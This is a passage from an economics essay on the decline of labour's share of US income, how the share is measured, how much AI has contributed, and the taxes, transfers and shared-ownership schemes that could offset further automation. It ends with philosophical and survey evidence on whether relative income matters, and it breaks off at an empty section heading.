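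Since 1986, American tax law has encouraged business owners to take pay for their work as profit by favouring "pass-through" firms, whose profits go straight onto their owners' personal tax returns. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, attribute a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017 to the shift towards such firms. The Becker Friedman Institute puts the whole fall at 5 percentage points, from 62.9 to 57.9 percent, so relabelling pay as profit would explain about 1.6 points.

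Taxes on production and imports can lower labour's measured share without changing what workers or owners receive. Suppose businesses produce 100 of output, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If the government then imposes customs duties of 5 and firms add them to their prices, output at market prices rises to 105 and labour's share falls from 60 to 57 percent, although workers and owners still receive 60 and 40. The Bureau doesn't correct for this, but the economist Joel Prakken does in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), because customs duties have recently surged.

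The Bureau's measure also counts depreciation as capital income, although owners must spend that money replacing worn-out equipment. Justin Wolfers removes it in his newsletter Platypus Economics, which raises labour's share from 54 to 64.3 percent. This implies that depreciation equals about 16 percent of business income. The correction could matter more as AI spreads, because chips lose value quickly. Heavy spending on them can lower the uncorrected labour share without giving owners any more to spend. But for now, Wolfers finds that labour's share is historically low with or without depreciation.

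Some employees are paid partly in company shares, and official statistics can miss what those shares later earn. Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan (2023), in *Human Capitalists*, find that counting equity pay removes about a third of the fall in labour's share in manufacturing. According to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026), high-skilled workers' share of manufacturing income fell from 17 percent in the 1980s to 11 percent in the 2010s if equity pay is excluded, but hardly fell if it is included.

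This third cannot be added to the third from pass-through firms, because one applies to manufacturing and the other to all corporations. Both corrections reclassify capital income as labour income, but little of it belongs to typical workers, because the people who receive it are mostly well paid.

| Measure of labour's share | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, nonfarm business | 63.9% (early 2000) | 52.7% (third quarter of 2026) |
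| Employee pay and benefits ÷ gross domestic income | | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Private nonfarm business, without production taxes | 69% (2000) | 61% (2022), and no lower by early 2026 |
| After depreciation | | 64.3% (2026) |
| Corporations, before correcting for pass-through firms | 62.9% (about 1980) | 57.9% (2017) |

### Total, share and level in 2026

The American economy is growing quickly. Output rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This means the economy grew by about 1.1 percent in those three months, which would add up to 4.3 percent over a year. The table gives Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for nonfarm businesses.

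| Third quarter of 2026 | On a year earlier | On the previous quarter, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +2.6% | +4.9% |
| Hours worked | +0.2% | 0.0% |
| Output per hour (productivity) | +2.4% | +4.9% |
| Hourly pay and benefits | +4.2% | +2.8% |
| The same, adjusted for consumer prices | +0.7% | +1.0% |

The yearly productivity figure replaces the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of 2.1 percent.

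Over the year, the total rose by 2.6 percent while workers' total real pay, counting the extra hours, rose by about 0.9 percent, so their share fell. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, applies the growth-rate identity by subtracting productivity growth from the growth of real hourly pay. For the past year, this gives a change in labour's share of 0.7 − 2.4, a fall of about 1.7 percent, or roughly 0.9 of a percentage point. The result is approximate because pay here is adjusted for consumer prices, the problem Crafts raised about Allen's figures.

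Profits rose much faster than pay. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output was 18.7 percent higher than a year earlier. According to the journalist Greg Ip, whom Bernstein quotes, real hourly wages have risen 3 percent since the end of 2019, while profits have risen 50 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in September that even the level of real hourly pay had fallen, to 0.1 percent lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, although the economy was growing. People fear that AI will bring this combination of falling pay and economic growth, but this case was very mild, and the next quarter's figures no longer showed it.

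These are averages, and lower-paid workers have recently done better than the average. Wolfers accepts the Treasury Secretary's point that their weekly earnings rose faster over the past year than those of middle and high earners. But wages are only part of income, and Wolfers cites Treasury estimates that the top 1 percent of families receive about a tenth of labour income and over half of capital income. If those proportions hold, each percentage point of total income that moves from labour to capital raises the top 1 percent's share by at least 0.4 percentage points, even if wages become more equal.

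Wolfers also estimates that a 5-point fall costs each worker about 10,000 dollars a year, since one percentage point of national income is about 300 billion dollars, or nearly 2,000 dollars per worker. Tabarrok's objection applies here, because the estimate holds only if output would have been just as large with a steady share. By the Bureau's measure, workers as a group have broken even since 2000 only if whatever lowered their share also made output 21 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

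Long (2026) objects in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* that when wages' share of income falls, the difference need not go to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 percent and taxes on production and imports by 87 percent, so the government received some of the difference. After-tax profits grew by 113 percent, but dividends and interest together grew by only 52 percent, because companies kept most of the extra profit to reinvest.

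Long is right about the taxes. The argument about reinvested profits is much weaker, because shareholders still own a company that keeps its profits, and they gain when its shares rise in value. Reinvestment is also how wealth becomes more unequal in Trammell's account.

### How much of the fall is due to AI?

Most of the fall in labour's share happened too early for AI to explain it. In Prakken's series, the share dropped by about 8 points between 2000 and 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the first quarter of 2026 the share had not fallen further. Prakken had expected AI to lower it, because AI agents can replace some workers almost perfectly and keep getting cheaper. He says the effect may be hidden in a few industries, may need more time, or may appear when statisticians revise the data.

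His series also ends just before the Bureau's measure fell another percentage point. Oil-driven inflation explains much of what happened in the second quarter. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.4 percent while real hourly pay fell at a rate of 3.3 percent, so about 70 percent of the gap that opened between them came from prices rising faster than pay. The third quarter is harder to dismiss, because productivity grew at its fastest rate since 2020 while hours didn't grow at all. This pattern is consistent with early automation, but also with one unusually good quarter.

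In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), New York Fed economists find that the labor share had fallen 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level, following a path similar to those in the recoveries of the 1980s and 1990s. All of the fall in payrolls' share of output between 2019 and 2024 occurred within industries, as it had after the two previous recessions. The economists see little evidence that this decline will turn out differently from earlier ones.

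Gregory Daco, EY-Parthenon's chief economist, says the productivity gains behind the falling share largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, tighter hiring and capital spending. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, similarly find from industry data that faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI explains little of the national pickup since late 2022.

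The pickup in productivity growth is also narrow. In a 2026 Kansas City Fed bulletin, Çakır Melek and Miller add up industries' contributions, starting with the weakest. The running total stays below zero until it covers about 64 percent of the economy, and a few of the strongest industries supply nearly all the gain. If a technology were already replacing workers everywhere, its effects would probably be more widespread.

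Even so, AI could be having an effect that is too small to detect. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes that economists recognised the productivity surge of the 1990s only when it was well under way. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, finds little evidence of job losses across the economy but some evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter certain occupations.

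So far AI has probably affected the economy more through companies' spending on it than through the work it does. Even that spending adds less to American output than one might expect, because many of the servers are imported. Net imports of large computers, mostly AI servers, have risen from about 50 billion dollars a year in 2023 to an annual rate of 450 billion. Buying an imported server leaves GDP unchanged, because its price is added as investment and subtracted as an import.

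### Rival explanations

If AI didn't cause most of the fall in labour's share, one possible cause is the growth of very large firms. Suppose a local restaurant pays 60 percent of its income to workers and a highly automated chain pays 40 percent. If the chain grows from half of the market to three quarters, labour's share in the restaurant trade falls from 50 to 45 percent, even though neither business changes the share it pays to workers. Wolfers reports that Joachim Hubmer and Pascual Restrepo found a similar pattern in manufacturing and retail. The New York Fed's method would count this as a change within an industry, so its results fit this explanation as well as they fit automation.

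Large firms may also face less competition, which lets them raise prices further above costs. Globalisation could have weakened workers' bargaining position without moving many jobs abroad, because an employer who can credibly threaten to move a factory may not have to raise pay. An April 2026 post on Liberty Street Economics proposes that the forces behind the long decline in interest rates also influence labour's share.

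These explanations overlap, since software helps large firms to grow and cheap communication helps them to produce abroad. Autor and Kausik find that labour's share rose slightly in Europe and Japan over much of the same period, so technology and trade that every rich country shares cannot fully explain the American decline. American tax law, competition policy and weak unions are more plausible explanations for the rest, but nobody has convincingly measured how much each contributed.

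### Wealth and AI share prices

Wealth has become more concentrated too. According to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026), the richest 1 percent of American households own 32.5 percent of household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, and the poorest half own 2.3 percent. The gap is also growing among the rich. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent has grown by 68 percent.

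Household wealth grew by a record 12.8 trillion dollars in the second quarter of 2026, to 195.9 trillion, and rising share prices accounted for 10.7 trillion of the increase, according to Megaw (2026), in *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*. *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the richest 1 percent own more than half of all stock wealth. If the stock gains were split in proportion to existing ownership, this group made over 5 trillion dollars in three months, more than the roughly 4.5 trillion that the poorest half of households own in total.

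AI companies clearly contributed, though none of these figures separates their stock from the rest of the market. The most visible case is SpaceX, a rocket and AI company. Elon Musk became the world's first trillionaire when it went public in June, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026).

A share price mostly reflects the profits investors expect a company to earn. If they expect AI to move income from labour to capital, wealth can become more concentrated years before any change appears in the income data. A crash in AI stocks, if those expectations prove wrong, would reduce the top 1 percent's share of wealth without making anyone else richer.

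The quarterly wealth figures are also partly estimates. The St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve combines quarterly totals with a household survey it runs only every three years. Between surveys, the Federal Reserve has to infer who owns the shares that have risen in value.

### What this implies about full automation

Labour still receives more than half of business income, so the United States is nowhere near full automation. If the Bureau's measure of labour's share kept falling at its average pace since 2000, about 0.4 percentage points a year, it would reach zero in about 125 years. Full automation would involve a different process from the one behind the past decline, so this figure is not a forecast.

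Nobody can tell from the data where labour's share will end up. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, economies heading for capital shares of 0, 36 and 100 percent look almost identical for 75 years. A steady labour share in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against Trammell's prediction, and a record low is weak evidence for it.

Stronger evidence of automation would be a fall in labour's share that lasted several years and remained after correcting for taxes, depreciation and relabelled income, while productivity rose quickly in most industries and prices were stable. This would show that machines were replacing workers faster than before, but not whether capital's share would settle at perhaps 60 or 70 percent, as in Albrecht's Scenario B, or keep rising towards 100, as in his Scenario C.

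## How much redistribution would be needed, and by what means

Nobody knows where labour's share will settle, but it is possible to work out how much money a government would have to move at any given share. The amount depends on the goal. A government might want to keep workers' absolute level of income at what it would have been without AI, or it might want to keep their relative share, which usually costs much more. As fractions of output:

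transfer that keeps the level = break-even share − actual share

transfer that keeps the share = old share − actual share

In a September 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok estimates the transfer needed to keep the level under three views of AI. The baseline without AI, taken from his break-even example, is ten years of 2 percent growth with a labour share of 60 percent. The last column of the table adds the transfer needed to keep the share.

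| View of AI | Yearly growth | Labour's share | Transfer that keeps the level | Transfer that keeps a 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces few tasks profitably | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| Also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | 0 | 8.6% of GDP |
| Displaces three quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP | 37.1% of GDP |

In the last row, maintaining workers' income level looks manageable, but maintaining their share of total income would mean transferring almost as much money per person each year as the economy produces per person today.

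Tabarrok's reassuring result depends on very fast growth accompanying a low labour share. If labour's share fell to 22.9 percent while the economy grew by 5 percent a year, the transfer needed to maintain the level of workers' income would be about 22 percent of GDP. With growth of 2.1 percent a year, it would be over 36 percent. Tabarrok agrees that redistribution would be very difficult in that case.

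He also treats labour as one group. In the middle row, workers as a whole end up about 5 percent better off than they would have been without AI. But suppose that some of them, who would have earned a fifth of all pay, lose half their income. Making up their losses would cost about 5 percent of GDP, nearly as much as the transfer in the last row.

Tabarrok suggests that the government could provide much of the compensation by cutting payroll taxes, which now raise about 6 percent of GDP, and taxing consumption instead. This would help less if labour's share fell to 22.9 percent, the scenario in which workers need the most compensation. Because payroll taxes come out of pay, they would then raise only about 2.3 percent of GDP at today's rates. Abolishing them would cover less than half of the 5.3 percent of GDP needed, and workers would pay part of the new consumption tax.

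### What AI would do to the budget

Faster growth raises tax revenue even without changes in the law. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how much this would help the US federal government over thirty years. They start from official projections, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent, and add four illustrative scenarios.

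| Who receives the extra income | Jobs | GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to current income | No change | +16% | 136% of GDP |
| The top fifth | No change | +16% | 126% |
| The top fifth | Unemployment up 1 point, participation in the labour force down 1 | +16% | 126% |
| Owners of capital in the top fifth | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | +35% | 126% |

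The extra growth in the last scenario is about twice as large as in the others, but debt ends up no lower, because American law taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects 15 percent of the additional capital income, compared with an average of 25.9 percent of the income of the top fifth. If the same gains went to both workers and owners in the top fifth, debt would fall to 81 percent of GDP.

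Much of the improvement comes from letting some people's relative share fall. In the first scenario, debt is 39 points lower than in the official projections, and 30 of those points come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, public pensions rise only with prices once a person has retired, so retirees' pensions keep their purchasing power while everyone else gets richer. Dynan and colleagues doubt voters would accept this for thirty years, since American governments have usually let most other kinds of spending keep pace with GDP.

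In the last scenario, people outside the top fifth who keep their jobs are no poorer, but their share of income shrinks. If their share would otherwise have been 48 percent, as it was for the lower four fifths of households in 2024, it falls to about 36 percent. Restoring it would cost about 12 percent of GDP.

### Cash for people who lose income

Cash payments can protect people's incomes without doing much to change their shares of total income. Unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of an American worker's wage for 26 weeks, which is too short for someone whose occupation has disappeared. Wage insurance pays people who find a new job at lower pay. Until 2022, an American programme gave workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that the programme raised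 employment and earnings in the short run, but wage insurance can't help people who don't find a new job.

A universal basic income goes to everyone, whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each American 15,000 dollars a year would cost over 5 trillion dollars, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. That is about 17 percent of national income. If average income grew 2.6-fold, as in Tabarrok's fastest scenario, the same real payment would cost between 6 and 7 percent. A payment that rose with average income would still cost 17 percent, but its recipients would keep their place relative to everyone else.

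Replacing existing benefits with a basic income would save money but could hurt the poor, because existing programmes give more to poor families and elderly or disabled people. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts strongly favour targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supports a basic income and a job guarantee. The AI company Anthropic proposes to start with longer unemployment insurance and move towards a basic income if unemployment passes its historical peaks, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*.

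### What to tax

How much a basic income reduces inequality depends on who pays for it. In the ten-person economy, AI has raised total income to 300, of which the owner receives 210 and the nine workers receive 10 each. Suppose the workers spend everything they earn, while the owner spends 110 and saves 100. The government collects 60 and pays 6 to each person, and total income doesn't change.

| Source of the 60 | Each worker has | The owner has | Gini coefficient |
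|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 10 | 210 | 0.60 |
| Equal tax rate on all spending | 13 | 183 | 0.51 |
| Equal tax rate on all income | 14 | 174 | 0.48 |
| Tax on capital income | 16 | 156 | 0.42 |
| Equal ownership of assets that earn 60 | 16 | 156 | 0.42 |

The workers had about 6.7 each before AI, so they need no transfer to keep that level. Restoring their old 60 percent share would take a tax of about 48 percent on the owner's capital income.

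In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka ask which of these sources would last. They divide production into equipment, including chips and robots, and the thinking that directs it, which can come from people or AI software. Each is of little use without the other. Once AI can do all the thinking, software becomes abundant and equipment becomes the bottleneck, so equipment owners eventually receive nearly all income. A "token tax" on each unit of text an AI model processes would reduce inequality at first, but its revenue would then shrink relative to the economy.

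This case against the token tax is weaker than it looks, because software's share of income vanishes only if software keeps improving faster than equipment accumulates. Growiec and colleagues also assume that thinking and equipment grow equally fast in the long run, which under their own formula would keep software's share constant. Their argument for taxing equipment holds whether or not software's share vanishes.

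A government could tax chips and robots directly, or sell permits to build them. Under one proposal, countries would cap the production of computing power and robots, auction the permits and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to pay before they built anything, which would make the charge harder to avoid than a tax on later profits. Electricity use would be easy to measure and tax, but companies would pay less as their chips became more efficient.

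One advantage of taxing land is that nobody can move it abroad or make less of it in response. But a tax on land and other natural resources cannot raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5 percent of income outside cities. That is close to the 5.3 percent of GDP that would maintain the level of workers' income in Tabarrok's fastest scenario, and about a seventh of what would maintain their share. In practice a government would collect less, because it is hard to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system.

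Trammell and Patel especially favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. They cite an estimate that about half of the money people leave behind is just what they hadn't spent when they died, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other capital taxes do. But the tax applies only once a generation. A 50 percent inheritance tax every 30 years would cut a fortune's average annual growth from 16 percent to about 13 percent, still far above the growth rate of a fortune growing by 6 percent a year.

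Taxing consumption at a constant rate gives people no reason to save less, because they pay the same rate whenever they spend. It also reaches old fortunes when their owners spend them. But the largest savers can put off paying for decades while their share of wealth keeps growing. The tax would also miss anything that AI systems used for purposes other than human consumption. Trammell adds that if the rate rises with spending and the government cannot commit to it, the rich may shift their spending to years when taxes are low.

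### Sharing ownership instead of income

Universal basic capital gives every person ownership of assets that earn income. In the table it has the same effect as a capital tax that funds a fixed basic income, but the two diverge over time. If the assets grow tenfold, so do the payments, whereas a government would have to keep increasing the basic income to match. Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital for this reason, and because it makes both wealth and the income from it more equal. They think a capital tax could equalise incomes just as well if the basic income were linked to capital income, but it would give owners more reason to hide their capital or lobby for smaller payments.

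People must not be able to sell their claims, or those who need money will sell to those who have it and ownership will become concentrated again. Trammell and Patel suggest a related rule, a limit on how fast people may spend their assets, to keep families from permanently losing everything.

The harder problem is how the public acquires the assets. If the government takes shares from companies without paying, investors bear the cost just as they would under a tax, and they may invest less if they expect it to happen again. If the government borrows to buy shares, the public gains only the difference between the return on the shares and the interest on the debt. Share prices already include the profits that investors expect from AI, so a fund that pays the market price makes an unusual gain only if AI turns out better for owners than investors expected. The fund would still be useful insurance,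 because workers would most need the money in that case.

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue for spreading ownership before AI makes a few people very rich. They call this predistribution, and suggest that AI companies could contribute shares in return for using publicly funded research, or that every citizen could receive an allowance of computing power. Their main model is Norway's oil fund, whose money comes from a 78 percent tax on oil profits. The same tax on profits from chips and robots would discourage production far more, because they still have to be built, while Norway's oil already existed.

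Dynan and colleagues list further choices for such a fund. If it bought shares only in public companies, it would miss the private ones that Trammell expects to gain most, but investing in start-ups would be complicated and bring some embarrassing losses. Putting shares into individual accounts would give people a stronger sense of ownership, but some would invest badly.

One suggestion is to pass a law now under which a public fund would start buying stocks if capital's share of income rises above a set level. The law would have to say how to measure that share, since subtracting depreciation alone lowers it by about 10 percentage points. Stock prices would also probably rise before the income data did, so a fund that waited for the data could pay much more.

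### Taxing capital and growth

Trammell and Patel conclude that under full automation, a global tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes would be "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They think taxing the rich would be easier to justify than it is today, because it would no longer discourage hard work. But they expect such taxes to damage growth more than they do now. Growth in rich countries today depends mostly on better technology, whereas in a fully automated economy it would depend on how much owners reinvest. A tax that reduced saving would therefore lower the growth rate year after year.

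Suppose machines return 20 percent a year, and owners save 80 percent of their after-tax income. Everyone else lives on the tax revenue and spends all of it. The economy grows by 14.4 percent a year with a 10 percent tax on capital income, and by 8 percent with a 50 percent tax. The higher tax raises five times as much revenue in the first year, but the lower tax raises more after 28 years and about 3.6 times as much after 50. People without capital would eventually receive much more in absolute terms under the lower tax, but only 10 percent of all income instead of 50. This conflict between their share and their absolute income would be milder if they saved part of what they received.

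Albrecht objects that a capital tax would hurt workers as long as their labour still matters. Savers want a minimum return after tax. If the government taxes the return, they build fewer machines, until each one earns enough to cover both the tax and that minimum. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall.

In the example with an elasticity of substitution of 2, firms pay 8 percent a year for capital, of which 5 points cover depreciation and 3 go to savers. A 25 percent tax on savers' return raises what firms must pay to 9 percent, which leaves savers with the same 3 points after tax. Capital per worker eventually falls by 39 percent and wages by 12 percent. Even if workers receive all the revenue, they end up 2.7 percent poorer. If the elasticity is 1 and capital receives a third of income, wages fall by about 6 percent and workers lose 0.5 percent after receiving the revenue.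 So the tax does more harm when machines are better substitutes for people, as Albrecht says.

These results hold in the long run and assume that savers will not accept a return below 3 percent. At first, a tax falls on the owners of existing machines, because those machines have already been built. People who want to accumulate capital regardless of its return would keep saving even below 3 percent.

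Albrecht sees a contradiction in Trammell and Patel's view. Capital can outgrow labour only if it responds strongly to returns, but redistribution requires it to respond weakly to taxes. This objection is persuasive for the transition, when returns are close to the minimum that savers accept, but much less so for full automation. If machines return 20 percent and savers require 3 percent, a 25 percent tax on returns still leaves savers with 15 percent, so they have good reason to keep saving. The tax slows growth, but there are hardly any wages left for it to reduce.

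### Capital that can leave

If only one country raises its tax, owners can leave their existing factories in place and build new ones abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who responds to a tax in one by putting all new investment into the other. The low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade if the return is 5 percent a year, and in less than a year if it is 100 percent.

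Full automation would make capital even easier to move, and a tax haven that attracted enough robot factories might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think countries would have to agree on a common tax, and hope AI will help monitor and enforce the agreement.

Albrecht points out that even a perfect agreement would not stop people from saving less. Some partial solutions need no agreement. A country could charge companies according to what they sell to its residents, wherever they produce it, as in one proposal for universal basic capital. This works best for large countries, whose customers companies cannot do without, and does little for countries whose people have almost nothing to spend.

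### Steering AI towards work for people

A government could also try to stop labour's share from falling. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) distinguishes technologies by how they affect the value of human skills. A robot that installs cables replaces electricians and lowers labour's share. A faster cable stripper leaves the share about the same. Fibre-optic networks and heating systems that sense when a room is occupied give electricians new things to learn and install, which raises the share.

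New tasks like these have been an important source of jobs. By 2018, over 60 percent of American workers were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But since 1980 many of the new specialties have required a lot of formal education, so they have done little to help the factory and office workers whose jobs machines took over.

Acemoglu and colleagues think companies automate too much, partly to avoid sharing profits with workers. Suppose a firm pays a worker 30 dollars an hour, though the worker would produce only 20 dollars' worth an hour in another job. A machine that does the same work costs 25 dollars an hour. The firm saves 5 dollars an hour by automating, but the machine uses up 25 dollars of resources to free someone who then produces 20. Total output falls by 5 dollars an hour, and labour's share falls too.

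Their nine proposals include paying for AI tools that help teachers and nurses, and ending tax rules that favour machines over workers. Dynan and colleagues report that the effective federal tax rate on new equipment is around 6 percent, while payroll taxes add roughly 15 percent to the cost of employing someone.

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans doubts that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will help workers. An AI tool for teachers might make good teachers more productive, or it might let many more people teach well and so lower teachers' pay. Acemoglu and colleagues classify tools with the second effect as ambiguous, but Gans replies that education has the same effect and that nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. He also complains that few of the nine policies address a specific market failure. The tax reform is an exception, because it removes a known distortion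 without requiring officials to predict what a technology will do.

Even well-chosen steering faces Trammell and Patel's objection that rising wages eventually exceed the price of any machine that can replace a person. How long this takes depends mostly on how fast the machine gets cheaper. Suppose it costs ten times as much as a worker, and wages grow by 2 percent a year. Wages then take 116 years to catch up if the machine's price stays constant, but between nine and ten years if the price falls by 20 percent a year.

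Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they were sceptical of AGI arriving soon, and steering is worth much more if they are right. New tasks could support several generations of workers if AGI takes a century to arrive, but if it takes ten years, steering would mainly give a government time to set up the taxes or public ownership it would need afterwards.

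## When a smaller share of a larger total makes people worse off

Keeping workers' absolute income from falling usually takes a much smaller transfer than keeping their share of total income from falling. Whether the smaller transfer is enough depends partly on whether people have reason to care about their share once their absolute income is secure.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that inequality is not wrong in itself. In the ten-person economy, AI raises each worker's income from 6.7 to 10 and the owner's from 40 to 210. If 10 is enough to live well on, Frankfurt would not object to this outcome.

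Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) set out what he called the levelling down objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, anything that removes inequality must be an improvement in at least one way. Suppose a fire destroys most of the machines and leaves all ten people with 5 each. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0, so someone who holds this view must accept that the fire was good in one way, even though it made everyone poorer. Replying that the fire was bad overall doesn't answer the objection, which is that nothing about the fire was good. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), Parfit wrote that the objection has considerable force but is not decisive.

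His alternative, the Priority View, is that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares being worse off to being high on a mountain, where climbers would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. The Priority View considers only absolute levels, yet it still favours moving money from the owner to the workers, who are worse off than they might have been. Charles Jones calls the total available for redistribution "enormous" in a world where AI changes everything, though he wonders whether the transition will be hard.

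### Objections to the gap itself

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *When Does Equality Matter?*, replies that narrowing an income gap can be worthwhile even if it makes no poor person richer. One of his reasons is status. As Adam Smith noticed, people can be so much poorer than those around them that they cannot go out in public without shame. Another reason is domination, because a few people who own almost everything can control where others work, what they can buy and what their lives are like.

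Smith's observation is also a problem for Frankfurt, because it means that having "enough" depends partly on what other people have. Suppose a respectable life takes half the average income. In the ten-person economy, the average rises from 10 to 30, so the workers fall below the line even though their incomes rise by half. If the line depends on the median income instead, which is what the workers earn, none of them falls below it. The median standard seems closer to what Smith had in mind, since nobody need be ashamed of living like nine tenths of the population. Shame is therefore a stronger objection when a few people fall far behind than when a few get far ahead, so domination is the greater worry in the ten-person economy.

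Scanlon objects to some gaps but not others. He cites a life expectancy for men of 74.2 years in the United States and 37.1 in Malawi. The Malawian figure appals him, but the American one matters mainly because it shows that the early deaths are avoidable. He does object to a smaller gap within the United States, where white men in the ten healthiest counties can expect to live 76.4 years and black men in the ten least healthy 61. He assumes that this is partly because public agencies serve some people better than others, though they owe them all the same care. By this reasoning, if AI medicine reached rich countries first, people elsewhere could complain that their deaths were avoidable, and people whose own government served them last could also complain of unequal treatment.

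Scanlon argues in *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018) that inequality can also be unfair because nobody can justify the institutions that produce it. This objection would matter more under full automation, because high pay can be defended today when it draws people into useful work, but that defence would not cover someone who had merely inherited robots.

### One group, two preferences

Suppose a group receives 1 percent of an economy's resources. If the total grows to 1,000 times its original size and the group's share falls to 0.1 percent, the group receives 100 times as much as before.

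Economists often assume logarithmic utility, in which every tenfold increase in what a person has is worth the same to them. A member of this group with such preferences gets two tenfold increases. They would have gotten three if the group had kept its 1 percent, so losing nine tenths of the share took away a third of the possible improvement. Someone who cares only about the fraction the group controls gets nothing from the growth and loses nine tenths of what they value.

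A person can fall between these extremes without caring about rank. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch pointed out that economic growth cannot create more of some things people want, such as quiet beaches and senior jobs. A degree that gets its holder an interview stops doing so once every applicant has one. Hirsch called such things positional goods, and expected people to compete harder for them as growth met their material needs.

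Goods in fixed supply are the easiest kind to model. If everyone spends the same fraction *w* of their budget on them, each group gets a fraction of these goods equal to its share of income. With logarithmic utility:

change in utility = (1 − w) × change in log(level) + w × change in log(share)

Here the level counts only ordinary goods, whose supply grows 1,000 times. The group ends up with 100 times as many ordinary goods but only a tenth as much of the goods in fixed supply. If it spends a fraction w of its budget on goods in fixed supply, its overall change, measured in tenfold steps, is 2(1 − w) − w, or 2 − 3w. The group is better off as long as w is less than two thirds.

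| Spending on goods in fixed supply | As good as multiplying everything the group consumes by |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 30% | 13 |
| 67% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.1 |

Natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income today, which suggests that the top rows of the table are more realistic for now. Hirsch predicted that people would move down the table as they got richer. Inventors might slow this by finding substitutes, as they have for most scarce products, but leadership positions are hard to substitute for.

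### What surveys of happiness show

The economist Richard Easterlin reported in 1974 that richer Americans said they were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans on average had become no happier since the 1940s, despite large gains in income. This is what one would expect if people cared only about their relative income.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Easterlin in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in rich countries are more satisfied than people in poor ones, and that the gap is about as large as the one between people in the same country whose incomes differ by a similar proportion. They found no income at which the benefit stops. Easterlin and colleagues answered in 2010 that over ten years or more, countries whose incomes grow faster do not become happier faster. The dispute isn't settled, and the United States still doesn't fit Stevenson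 and Wolfers's findings well.

Comparisons with people nearby have clearer effects. Erzo Luttmer found in 2005 that a rise in neighbours' earnings lowers Americans' reported happiness about as much as a similar fall in their own income. In a 2012 experiment, David Card and colleagues told randomly chosen University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Employees who earned less than the median for their kind of job in their department became less satisfied, while those who earned more became no more satisfied. When Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed people at Harvard in the 1990s, about half said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Far fewer would give up holiday time to have more of it than others.

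Read literally, these results give opposite answers for the group whose share falls to 0.1 percent. Stevenson and Wolfers's finding implies that people put little weight on comparison with others, so the group gains a great deal. Luttmer's implies that they put nearly all the weight on it. But Luttmer measured comparison with neighbours, and if the neighbours belong to the same group, their incomes also rise 100-fold. The group would then be about as happy as before, and less happy only if its members compared themselves with the people who own the machines. These predictions are extrapolations, because no survey has followed a population through a 100-fold rise in income.

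### Would abundance make people fight less?

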